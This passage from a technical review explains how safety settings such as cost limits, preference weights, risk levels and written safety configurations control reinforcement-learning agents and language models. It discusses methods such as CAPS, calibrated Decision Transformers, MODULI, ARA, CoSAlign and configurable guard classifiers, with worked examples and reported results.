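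The method could underestimate cost because it trains two networks for each estimate and uses the lower value when it looks ahead. This counters the tendency to overestimate reward, but a cost estimate that is too low would let unsafe actions pass the check.

### Checking each action as the system runs

SaFormer (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rejects actions whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) took this idea further in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CAPS, removes the limit from the network's inputs.

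In its main version, CAPS trains one policy to earn as much reward as possible and another to incur as little cost as possible. It also trains estimates of future reward and future cost. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Ask both policies for an action.
2. Add the estimated future cost of each action to the cost already incurred, and reject the action if the sum exceeds the limit.
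3. Take the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, take the one with the lowest estimated cost.

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 20 close passes and has already made 12. The fast policy would cross a busy square, adding an estimated 10, and the careful policy would wait, adding an estimated 6. Crossing would bring the total to 22, so the robot waits. If it had already made 15, the totals would be 25 and 21, both over the limit, and the robot would still wait because waiting adds fewer close passes.

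The cost estimate assumes that the careful policy takes over after the proposed action, so Step 2 checks whether the robot could still stay within the limit if it were careful from then on. This lets the fast policy control the robot for as long as enough budget remains, and it treats the limit as a maximum.

Chemingui and colleagues built CAPS on two existing offline reinforcement learning methods, IQL and SAC+BC. By the standard count, the IQL version was safe on 34 of 38 tasks, the SAC+BC version on 30, and Constrained Decision Transformer on 19. They also counted the safe tasks at each of six levels of strictness. The first number in each row is the limit for Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and the second is for the others.

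| Limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | Constrained Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |
| 60 and 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 and 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 and 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 and 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 10 and 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |

The standard count gives 34 safe tasks, more than the IQL version of CAPS managed at any single limit. The count is higher because a low cost ratio at a loose limit can offset a violation at a strict one. At the strictest limits in the table, CAPS failed on more than half of the tasks. The comparison with Constrained Decision Transformer is less certain at these limits, because that method also needs a target return, which Chemingui and colleagues had to extrapolate.

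One reason for the failures may be that the careful policy wasn't careful enough. The two policies share most of their network, which raised rewards but made the careful policy less cautious. In the SAC+BC version, on a task in which a car must reach a goal, a careful policy trained separately had a cost near zero and a slightly negative reward. With the shared network, its reward was 0.33 but its cost was about 20, so falling back on it could not enforce a limit of 10.

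CAPS also gave up reward. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the IQL version averaged 0.36, compared with 0.54 for Constrained Decision Transformer.

The method comes with a guarantee. If the cost estimates are perfect, the expected cost from the start of an episode is at most

max(κ, V) + T × ε

V is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, and T is the number of steps. ε measures how much luck matters. The same action can lead to different situations, and ε is the largest possible difference between the lowest costs achievable from them. In a fully predictable environment, ε is zero, and CAPS either meets the limit or comes as close as any policy could.

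The guarantee weakens quickly when the environment is partly random. In an episode of 200 steps with ε at 0.1, the extra term is 20, so a limit of 20 guarantees only that the expected cost is at most 40.

Perfect estimates are also hard to get from recorded data. Chemingui and colleagues tried estimating the future cost of continuing with each policy, instead of assuming a switch to the careful policy. These estimates were often above the limit, so the program kept choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost and earned little reward. Underestimates would have been more dangerous.

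### Calibrating the request

A user who wants a cost of 20 can ask for a lower one. For example, if a robot makes 45 close passes when asked for 20, a request for 5 might bring it down to 18.

A simple way to make a cost limit hold is to request a fixed fraction of it. Su and colleagues gave Constrained Decision Transformer targets of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the true limit. On Car-Circle, the average ratio of cost to limit fell from 0.90 at the 100% target to 0.61 at the 70% target. On medium driving with average traffic, it stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 across all four targets. The ratio on that driving task was 0.75 in the paper's main results, so some detail of the set-up, perhaps the target return, matters more there than the requested cost.

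Wachi and colleagues measure the response curve instead. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, trains a Constrained Decision Transformer on recorded runs and then searches for a good combination of target return and target cost.

1. Start with requests that should be safe. In the trials, these had target costs between 0 and 5 and hand-picked ranges of target returns.
2. Run the policy for 20 episodes with one request, and record the average return and cost.
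3. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements. This statistical model predicts the result of untried requests from similar ones and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Try another request only if its cost is very likely to be below the limit. The program first explores to find more safe requests, then looks for the one with the highest return.

For step 4, the program adds a margin of a standard deviations to the predicted cost, with

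a = √[2 × ln(N × j² × π² / (6Δ))]

N is the number of possible requests, j counts the measurements so far, and Δ is the accepted probability of failure. With 1,000 possible requests and a 5% chance of failure, a starts at about 4.6. If the limit is 20 and the predicted cost is 12 with a standard deviation of 1, the upper estimate is 16.6, so the program may try the request. If the standard deviation is 2, the upper estimate is 21.1, so the program does not try it.

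In the trials, this method kept the average cost over five runs within both limits, 20 and 40, on all nine tasks. The benefit was clearest on Ant-Circle, where calibrating the request at a limit of 20 cut the same trained network's cost from 45 to 15, while its reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. The network had already learned to act carefully enough to meet the limit, but the uncalibrated request didn't produce that behaviour.

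The search doesn't always find the best request. On Ant-Run, the reward fell from 0.78 at a limit of 20 to 0.70 at a limit of 40, although any request that satisfies the stricter limit also satisfies the looser one.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − Δ, all the requests tried during the search satisfy the limit. They assume that the first request is safe, that the Gaussian process describes the response curve correctly (which their theorem on actual and requested returns helps to justify), and that the cost changes no faster than a known rate as the request changes. In the trials, they followed earlier work and set this rate to zero, which taken literally means that the request has no effect on the cost. The safety of the search then depended only on the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates. Most requests tried during the search were safe, but a few exceeded the limit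 before the method recovered.

Calibration requires running the robot in the real environment before anyone knows the right request. Testing 30 requests for 20 rounds each would take the delivery robot 600 rounds. Strict limits need more, because the margin takes up a larger share of the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, and a request has an average cost of 2 per round with a standard deviation of 4. Without data from neighbouring requests, the robot would need about 37 rounds of that request before the upper estimate fell below 5. The result also applies only to similar conditions, so a calibration from quiet mornings could fail when the school day ends.

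### When no recorded run is near the limit

The differences between these methods matter most when the limit is outside the range of the data. The lowest cost in the delivery robot's records is 4, so they contain no example that meets a limit of 2.

Boundary-to-Region cannot produce a policy for this limit, because it would delete all 1,000 rounds. At a limit of 5, it would keep one round. These limitations are inconvenient, but the engineer finds out about them before the robot leaves the depot.

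RCDT would produce an action for this request. Its weights can make careful rounds count for more but can't create any, and a starting label of 2 is as unfamiliar to the network as before. The penalty on estimated cost may make the robot more careful in general, but the user couldn't tell from the method whether the robot had responded to the number 2.

CAPS only compares the limit with a sum, so a limit of 2 is not an unfamiliar input. The careful policy may even do better than every recorded round, because it learns from single steps rather than whole rounds. If the policy can't get its cost down to 2, the response curve levels off at the lowest cost it can achieve. An engineer can also check the cost estimate at the start of the route, where an estimate of 9 would warn that the limit is out of reach. That estimate is least reliable where the records contain few careful actions.

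A run-time check can do little if none of the proposed actions is careful enough. SaFormer's proposals all come from a network trained to imitate the recorded data, and in Zhang and colleagues' test it exceeded every limit set below the range it was trained on. CAPS adds a policy trained specifically to minimise cost, which might avoid this problem, but Chemingui and colleagues didn't test this by removing the low-cost runs from their data. They used the same limits for every task in a simulator, regardless of how each task's recorded costs were distributed, so the failures at the strictest limits could be due to scarce data or to limits that no policy can meet.

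Calibration can only select from behaviour that the network already has. For a limit of 2, it also needs a first request with a cost of 2 or less. If the most careful request leads to 9 close passes, the search has no safe place to start. The engineer learns this from measurements rather than an estimate, but only after the robot has made those close passes.

If neither the records nor the trained policies contain the required behaviour, the remaining option is to collect it, as Zhang and colleagues did by running new trials of SaFormer. To run such trials for the route past the school, the robot would need a simulator or an empty street.

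## Experiments with preference weights and risk levels

Preference weights and risk levels control harm less directly than a cost limit does. They set how the system compares its options, and the amount of harm depends on what it then chooses. Some agents have failed to respond to a preference weight, or have responded in the wrong direction, even after training on the whole range of weights.

### Trade-offs that no weights can select

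For two objectives, a policy that follows its weights maximises

w × R₁ + (1 − w) × R₂

R₁ and R₂ are the average returns on the two objectives, and w is the weight on the first. The Pareto front is the set of best trade-offs, which are results where no other policy does at least as well on both objectives and better on at least one.

Suppose the delivery robot has three driving styles, each with a score from 0 to 10 for speed and for distance from people. The last three columns give the weighted sum of the two scores for different weights on speed.

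| Style | Speed | Distance | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

All three styles are on the Pareto front, but no weights select the balanced one. Its weighted sum is always 4, and at least one of the other styles always scores 5 or more. A user who moves the weight on speed from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore switches the robot from its most careful style to its fastest. More training data would not remove this jump, because the robot is already choosing the style with the highest weighted sum. If the balanced style scored 6 on both objectives, it would have the highest sum at every speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

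A robot that chose between the fast and careful styles by tossing a coin each morning would average 5 on both objectives, which beats the balanced style. But it would still ignore pedestrians completely on its fast rounds. A user who cares about every round could instead require a distance score of at least 4 each time. The balanced style would then be the fastest one allowed, so the limit would select a trade-off that no choice of weights can.

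Another option is to change how the weights combine the objectives. The Tchebycheff rule multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best possible score by that objective's weight, then selects the style whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for the fast and careful styles and 3 for the balanced one, so the rule selects the balanced style. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) cites a proof that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the best result under a smoothed version of this rule. *One Model, Many Goals* applies a smoothed version to language models.

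Weighted sums also can't enforce a strict priority, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out. This matters for safety because, if speed has any weight at all, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a close pass.

The scale of the scores can also distort the user's request. Training programs often divide rewards by how much they vary, to keep learning stable. Suppose a program does this separately for each objective, and speed scores vary four times as much as distance scores. A request for equal weights then has the same effect as weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on distance. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) proves that if the objectives all vary by different amounts, only requests that put all the weight on one objective avoid this distortion. The distortion also changes as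 the policy learns. Combining the objectives first and then rescaling the total avoids the problem.

### Three games and 30 sets of weights

In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether agents trained across the whole range of weights follow those weights. They used three computer games and split the reward in each into three objectives. In Tetris, the agent earned reward for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, it earned reward for eating food and the remains of other snakes, and lost reward for collisions. In a simplified multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), it earned reward for gaining experience and destroying enemy towers, and lost reward for dying.

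The researchers compared an agent that receives the weights with two that don't, one trained on an ordinary single reward and the other trained with changing weights it never saw. They trained 30 copies of each agent for each game and selected the best by game performance and by return at equal weights. They then ran the selected agents at 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

The table shows, for the agent that receives the weights, the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on it.

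| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing lines | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating remains | −0.66 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| MOBA | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
| MOBA | Destroying towers | 0.06 |

Even an ideal agent could have a value somewhat below 1, because the same weight on rotation can go with very different weights on the other two objectives, and the agent would rotate more under some combinations than others. The Tetris agent also responded when its weights changed during a game. When the researchers moved all the weight to rotation halfway through a run of 1,000 steps, the agent rotated pieces much more often after a short delay.

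The value of −0.66 is a more serious problem, because it means that the more weight a user put on eating remains, the less of that reward the agent earned. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design, since the rewards differ greatly in size. Eating remains earns 0.01, eating food earns 0.1, and a collision earns −1. Such a small reward for remains could explain why the agent responded weakly to the weight, but not why it responded in the wrong direction. The reversal may arise because the weights sum to one, so raising the weight on remains lowers the weight on avoiding collisions. The snake may then die sooner and have less time to eat.

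The results are better for the objectives that most resemble caution. Avoiding collisions in Snake had the highest correlation in the study, and avoiding death in the MOBA had a moderate one. Collisions and deaths each carry a penalty of 1, which is large compared with most of the other rewards. A designer who gives a safety objective a small reward should expect weaker control over it.

Standard scores didn't show which agent was following the weights. Hypervolume, the most common one, measures how much of the space of possible results is matched or beaten by at least one of the agent's results. In the MOBA, the agent with a single fixed reward scored 1.33 and the agent that receives the weights scored 0.37. In Snake, they scored 1.17 and 1.02. The agent with the fixed reward also had the higher expected utility in both games. It often played better, and neither score depends on which request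 led to which result. A third score, sparsity, measures the gaps between neighbouring results and treats small gaps as good. The only adjustable agent ranked last on sparsity in all three games because its results were more spread out.

Rarity in training can't explain these failures, because the agent was trained on weights from the whole range. So good coverage in training is not enough to show that a setting works. An engineer who finds a failure at a rare setting should also check common settings before concluding that a lack of data caused it.

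### Why training on every weight may not be enough

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why policies of this kind often fail to cover the full range of trade-offs. One is that training combines the objectives into a single number too early, so their learning signals interfere with one another. The other is that the network's internal representations of different weights become too similar, so it has little basis for acting differently when the weights change. Their method, D3PO, keeps the objectives separate for longer and penalises the network when its responses to different weights become too alike.

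Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, train one policy to produce results in the part of the Pareto front that the user's weights indicate. They report significantly better control than earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives. De las Heras Molins and colleagues object to how such studies measure control. Yang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the weights with those of the returns, and combined all the objectives into one figure, where one reversed objective out of six could easily go unnoticed. In the Snake experiment, cosine similarity was 0.78 both for the agent that received the weights and for the agent with a fixed reward.

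Reusing data can also narrow the range of weights that an agent learns from. An agent that trains by trial and error stores each step of its experience with the weights used at the time. To get more from this data, the training program can add copies with different weights, a technique called relabelling. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried random weights close to the original ones and weights that matched the proportions of the returns the agent had achieved. Across six simulated movement tasks, relabelling raised expected utility on four and hypervolume on five. On the humanoid task, expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613.

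Eight months later, Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with achieved proportions on 36 combinations of algorithm and task. It lowered performance in 19 of them, by as much as four standard deviations, and improved it in only one.

Their explanation starts with an agent in the hopper body that falls within a few dozen steps. The balance of speed and energy use it achieved before falling is weak evidence of the balance the user requested, but relabelling still treats the short episode as a correct example of what some user wanted. After many such episodes, the network that estimates the value of actions has been trained mostly on a narrow cluster of weights, even though the program requested weights from the full range.

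Bonin and colleagues measure the damage by the share of weights at which the agent's utility is less than 90% of what it would be without relabelling. In the harmful cases this share was large, and across the experiments a simple repair reduced it from 69% to 6%. The repair mixes the two sets of weights:

new weights = 0.75 × requested weights + 0.25 × achieved proportions

With this mixture, 16 of the 19 harmed combinations returned to their original performance, and the one that had improved still improved. Shianifar and colleagues may have had better results for the same reason, since many of their new weights were also close to the requested ones.

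The standard form of relabelling has another fault in how it handles costs. Weights can't be negative, so the program replaces any negative return with zero before working out the proportions. If the delivery robot makes 40 deliveries and 50 close passes, its returns are 40 and −50. The program changes these to 40 and 0, which gives weights of 1 for deliveries and 0 for safety. The careful round, with 14 deliveries and 4 close passes, gets the same weights. So every relabelled round would teach the robot to act for a user who doesn't care about pedestrians. Bonin and colleagues found that first rescaling each objective to a positive range removed most of the apparent harm on tasks with a cost objective.

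*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that the choice of training weights also matters for language models that receive the weights in their prompts.

### Recorded data clustered around the middle

Agents that learn from recorded runs can't try new weights during training, so gaps in the data are harder to avoid. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced D4MORL, the dataset that most of this research uses. It contains 1.8 million runs by simulated bodies on six tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. The objectives are usually speed and energy saving. Expert agents produced half the runs. The other half, called amateur data, come from the same agents with random changes to many of their actions.

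Zhu and colleagues adapted Decision Transformer and the simpler RvS to take preference weights as well as target returns. In their first design for Decision Transformer, the preference weights were a separate input and tended not to affect the network's output. They solved this by joining the weights to every other input. Nguyen and colleagues had found the same with target returns in 2022.

The target returns also have to suit the weights. A user might ask for both the highest recorded speed and the highest recorded energy saving, which no run achieved together. Zhu and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line that predicts suitable target returns from the weights, so the user only has to choose the weights.

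To test the effect of narrower data, they trained networks for the halfcheetah body on runs whose weights clustered around the middle of the range. Their sampling formula puts these weights between about one third and two thirds, so about two thirds of the 501 evenly spaced test weights fell outside the data. With amateur data, the hypervolume of the adapted RvS fell from 5.77 million to 4.80 million, while that of the recorded runs fell further, from 5.68 million to 4.21 million. The network therefore achieved a wider or better set of results than its data contained, but hypervolume doesn't show whether it produced each result when given the matching weights.

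### Gaps in the middle and missing ends

In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted each 50,000-run dataset in the same collection by the weight on the first objective, then deleted 30% of the runs in one of two ways. To test interpolation, they removed three separate blocks of 5,000 runs from inside the weight range. To test extrapolation, they removed 7,500 runs from each end.

For each missing weight, they compared the network's returns with the best returns expected there, as estimated by a separate network trained on the complete expert data. The error is the average squared distance between the actual and estimated returns. The table gives the error for networks trained on expert data, first in the gaps and then at the missing ends. The scale of the returns differs between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

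| Task | Decision Transformer | RvS | MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 710 → 980 | 160 → 370 | 140 → 250 |
| Halfcheetah | 180 → 430 | 100 → 290 | 70 → 170 |
| Hopper | 1,420 → 4,240 | 1,100 → 1,370 | 220 → 2,420 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,600 → 2,480 | 1,600 → 2,240 | 1,280 → 2,380 |
| Swimmer | 38 → 38 | 16 → 39 | 6 → 10 |
| Walker2d | 860 → 1,070 | 650 → 1,450 | 150 → 280 |

The error was larger at the missing ends than in the gaps in 17 of the 18 comparisons and equal in the other. MODULI's error at the ends was typically about twice its error in the gaps, but on the hopper it was 11 times as large. With amateur data, RvS and MODULI had larger errors at the ends on all six tasks.

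Apart from any effect of extrapolation, the test at the ends is harder partly because the requests are less like anything in the data. In the sorted data, the middle of a gap is 2,500 runs from the nearest remaining run, while the far end of the range is 7,500 runs away. A fairer comparison would use gaps and missing ends that reach equally far from the remaining runs.

The ends of the range matter most for safety because a worried user is more likely to put 0.95 of the weight on keeping a distance than to choose a middle value. But none of these tasks includes a count of harmful events, and neither do most of the experiments with target returns.

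Hypervolume again did not reflect poor performance in the gaps. On the expert walker2d data, the adapted RvS scored 5.14 million both with the complete data and with the three gaps, although its error in the gaps was more than four times MODULI's. Results on either side of a gap cover most of the same area, so the score barely changes if the network handles the weights in between badly. A simpler network that only copies recorded actions failed more visibly, with very low returns at the missing weights.

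### How MODULI extends a trend

MODULI uses a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The result is a short plan of future states that suits the requested weights, and another network works out the action that leads to the next state in the plan. With unfamiliar weights, the diffusion model tended to produce the plan for the closest familiar ones, so its response curve would level off at the edge of the data.

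To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues add a second network, which they call a slider. Training takes place in two stages, and use in two more:

1. Train the diffusion model on the recorded runs.
2. Make very small changes to familiar weights, of at most 0.001, and train the slider to predict how the model's output changes per unit of weight.
3. At run time, find the familiar weights closest to the user's request and start the plan from those.
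4. At each step of noise removal, move the weights part of the way towards the request and add the change that the slider predicts.

Suppose the weights on speed that were common in training end at 0.8 and the user asks for 0.9. The slider must then extrapolate over a distance of 0.1 from a trend learned from changes of 0.001. This can work if behaviour changes smoothly, as when a simulated swimmer gradually makes larger movements at higher speeds. But if the best behaviour jumps at 0.85, as the delivery robot's does at 0.5 in the three-style example, the trend below 0.8 would not show the jump.

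In tests on nine datasets with missing ends, the slider reduced the error and increased the hypervolume on most of them. Yuan and colleagues say only that MODULI fills some of the gaps and slightly extends the range of results at both ends. RvS still had a smaller error than MODULI at the ends on both expert hopper tasks, so even the more elaborate method doesn't make extreme weights reliable.

These tests were all run in simulation. *PCHC* (2026) describes a policy that takes preference weights as input and controls a humanoid body, and reports trials in a simulator and on a physical robot.

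### Risk levels and the shortage of bad outcomes

Preference weights set how much each objective counts, whereas a risk level sets how much bad outcomes count relative to good ones on the same objective. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is the risk level.

Suppose ten delivery rounds had 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 30 close passes. The ordinary average is 7. At a risk level of 20%, the CVaR is the average of the two worst rounds, which is 19. At 10% it is 30. At 100% it equals the ordinary average, so a policy at that level is neutral about risk, and policies at lower levels are more cautious.

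For returns, where low values are bad, the definition is

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ Z(τ) dτ, with τ from 0 to α

For each action, some agents learn to estimate Z(τ), the return that a share τ of outcomes falls below, instead of only the average return. To act at a risk level of 10%, such an agent draws random values of τ between 0 and 0.1, averages the estimates of Z(τ) for each action, and takes the action with the highest average.

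Low risk levels leave few outcomes to estimate from, even if the records cover every situation. Of 1,000 outcomes, a level of 5% uses only the worst 50, and a level of 1% uses only the worst 10. If the bad outcomes varied as much as the rest, an average over 10 of them would have a typical error about 10 times as large as an average over all 1,000. Bad outcomes often vary more than ordinary ones, which makes the error even larger. In the example with ten rounds, the CVaR at 10% depends entirely on the round with 30 close passes. If that round had included only 12, the ordinary average would have fallen from 7 to 5.2 and the CVaR from 30 to 12.

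A policy that takes the risk level as an input also needs training at each level. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method from the same year in which Choi and colleagues trained one policy on levels spread evenly over the range. They object that this requires far more experience. With an even spread, only about one training episode in a hundred has a level of 1% or lower. Data for strict levels is therefore scarce in two ways, because few episodes use those levels and few outcomes show what the policy should avoid at them. Drawing low levels more often would fix the first shortage but not the second.

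### Risk levels when conditions change

Schubert and colleagues tested how the risk level affects failures in a small grid world. The agent has to cross a gap between areas of lava, and wind sometimes turns it in the wrong direction. They calculated the values of the agent's actions for a light south wind, which turns it 25% of the time. They applied risk levels in steps of 0.1 to the same values and ran 100 episodes at each level.

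Under the original wind, the agent never failed at any risk level. When the wind kept its direction but turned the agent 90% of the time, the failure rate was 4% to 7%. The rate was 22% to 33% in a light wind from one new direction and 34% to 49% in a light wind from another. The best risk level was 0.1 for the first new direction and 0.9 for the second.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that the right level is hard to choose and matters more as conditions become riskier, but the evidence for a real difference between levels is weak. If ten policies all had a true failure rate of 44% and each ran for 100 episodes, the best and worst would typically differ by about 15 percentage points by chance. They found a difference of about that size under the second new direction, and the other differences are also no larger than chance would produce.

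No risk level protected the agent when the wind changed direction. A risk level makes a policy cautious only about the bad outcomes it has learned to predict. At a level of 0.1, the agent still acted as if the wind came from the south, so its precautions were for the wrong accidents. A user who lowers the risk level because the surroundings have changed may get very little extra safety.

The method that Schubert and colleagues propose, ARA, sets the level automatically from how unfamiliar the situation is. One network with random, fixed weights produces an output for each state, and a second learns to predict that output in the states the agent visits. The prediction error u is large in states unlike those seen in training, and the program sets

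α = e^(−u)

The program scales u so that it averages about 1. A completely familiar state has a level of 1, a state with average error has a level of 0.37, and one with three times the average error has a level of 0.05.

ARA was tested on simulated bodies whose mass and friction changed by up to 20% between episodes. On the ant, its final return was at least 14% higher than that of any agent with a fixed risk level. On the hopper, it about matched the best fixed level. The fixed levels ranked in opposite orders on the two bodies. A level of 0.25 was best for the ant but did poorly for the hopper, where 0.75 worked best. The paper reports up to seven times fewer failures with ARA than with fixed levels.

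ARA, rather than the user, sets the risk level, so its success is not evidence that a policy follows a level someone requests. It also sets the strictest levels in the least familiar states, where estimates of bad outcomes are based on the least data.

Bad outcomes are scarce in testing as well as in training, which makes it hard to check whether a policy follows a requested risk level. To find out whether the delivery robot behaves differently at 1% and at 5%, an engineer would have to compare its worst rounds at each level, and a thousand test rounds at the 1% level would yield only ten such rounds.

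## Experiments with safety settings for language models

A written safety configuration has an advantage over a number because the model has already learned what its words mean. The delivery robot can learn what a cost limit of 5 means only from rounds with a cost of about 5. Before anyone trains a language model to follow a policy, it has already learned about weapons, alcohol and office rules from other text, so it may be able to work out what an unfamiliar policy requires. Researchers have tested this with rules left out of the training data. Language models can also take numeric settings, but these seem to raise difficulties more like those of the simulated robots.

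### Training a model to follow written rules

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang et al., preprint 2024, published 2025) puts the safety configuration in the system prompt, the text that a deployer places before the user's messages. Its configuration for a games company allows blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. Only authorised staff may write a configuration, and the model's provider reviews it before use.

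The training method, CoSAlign, builds its own examples in four steps.

1. Sort the requests. A language model assigns about 40,000 user requests, many of them risky, to categories such as violence and privacy violation.
2. Write configurations. For each request, the program draws four sets of allowed categories and turns each set into text with a hand-written template. Some sets allow everything the request calls for, and others allow only part of it or nothing.
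3. Score replies. Language models write several replies, and another model lists the risks in each. A reply gets a large penalty for every forbidden risk, a medium one for not answering, and a small one for every allowed risk.
4. Train on pairs. The preferred reply contains nothing forbidden, and the rejected one has a larger penalty. The full set has 122,000 pairs.

The same request appears under both permissive and restrictive configurations, so the model can't do well by learning one fixed response to it. Eight categories give 256 combinations, and ten templates turn these into 2,560 different texts.

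To measure the result, Zhang and colleagues use

CoSA-Score = average of (helpfulness × compliance)

Helpfulness runs from 0 to 1. Compliance is 1 if the reply obeys the configuration and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal has a helpfulness of 0, so it doesn't change the total. Suppose a model receives 100 requests and refuses 50. It gives fully helpful answers to the other 50, of which 40 obey the configuration and 10 violate it. Its score is 0.3. A model that gives 30 fully helpful answers that obey the configuration and refuses the other 70 requests also scores 0.3, with no violations. Anyone who cares mainly about violations therefore needs the separate rates as well.

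### New categories in a familiar form

Zhang and colleagues left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training data. They then used 3,200 requests to test eight configurations, three of them based on the missing categories. In the table, "prompt only" means the model received the configuration without any CoSAlign training. GPT-4o went through only the first stage of that training, which teaches the model to copy the preferred replies and doesn't use the rejected ones.

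| Model | Score, trained configurations | Score, new configurations | Helpful and compliant, new | Helpful but violating, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 0.182 | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt and five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CoSAlign | 0.408 | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.264 | 0.212 | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o, first stage of CoSAlign | 0.361 | 0.288 | 50.8% | 16.5% |

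CoSAlign's score was 0.115 lower on the new configurations than on those it had trained on. But Llama's score with the prompt alone also fell, by 0.091, even though it had trained on neither group. Most of CoSAlign's drop therefore seems to come from the new configurations being harder rather than unfamiliar.

The gain over prompting came largely from the models answering more often. On the new configurations, CoSAlign nearly tripled both Llama's compliant answers and its violations, so about one helpful answer in six broke the rules both before and after training. Keeping that share steady still takes some ability to tell acceptable answers from violations, since the extra requests that the model now answers are presumably the riskier ones. For GPT-4o, the share rose from about 6% to 25%, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the second stage of training, which uses the rejected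 replies, is what keeps violations down.

The new configurations were fairly similar to the trained ones. They also came from templates and allowed or forbade whole categories. Llama's original training had also covered weapons and drugs. The experiment therefore tested how the model handled a new category name in a familiar template.

A second test, CoSApien, is less like the training data. Professional testers wrote five detailed configurations, for users such as a public prosecutor and a publisher in the Arab world, and 40 requests for each. Human judges gave the CoSAlign version of Llama a score of 0.597, with violations in 8% of replies. A less restricted version of Llama that received the configuration and five examples scored 0.363, with violations in 23.5%. Both models did worst on requests that the rules allowed only in part, but only 21 of the 200 requests were of this kind.

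### Classifiers that read the policy

A deployer can also give the configuration to a separate classifier, often called a guard, which judges the conversation. Many guards learn a fixed list of harms. Several papers, including *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), object that developers usually train and test a guard on the same list, so the tests don't show how it handles a different one.

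In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built DynaBench to test how well guard models detect violations of unfamiliar rules. Its training set has 40,000 policies assembled from 5,000 rules, none of which appears in the 543 test conversations. Many rules concern business rather than harm, such as a ban on offering discounts. The team measured F1, which combines the share of violations a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect guard scores 100%. Llama Guard 3, which accepts custom categories, scored 13.1%. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, scored 70.1%, and the team's own 8-billion-parameter guard scored 73.1%.

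Most of the improvement came from the variety of rules in training. Hoover and colleagues started from a small model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 26.7%. It scored 33.3% after training on ordinary safety data and 75.4% after the same amount of training on DynaBench policies.

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that existing models and classifiers often fail to generalise to new configurations. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) reads a configuration and a conversation and scores the last reply. The score can serve as a verdict or as a reward for training another model. For each training conversation, they use a language model to generate one category that would make the reply unsafe and one that would make it safe. They then add these categories to the configuration, or drop existing ones, and change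 the label to match. The table gives F1 on two tests that CSRM was not trained on.

| Model | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.0% | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.9% | 38.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 85.9% | 66.4% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CSRM without the invented categories | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| CSRM | 94.6% | 75.8% |

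CSRM was trained from Llama 3.1 8B, which already did well on DynaBench, so the training added only 2.4 points there. Jiang and colleagues suggest that plain Llama did well because DynaBench policies resemble general instructions. Training without the invented categories lowered the score below plain Llama's. Ordinary safety data seems to have tied the model more closely to the usual rules, and the varied configurations undid this effect.

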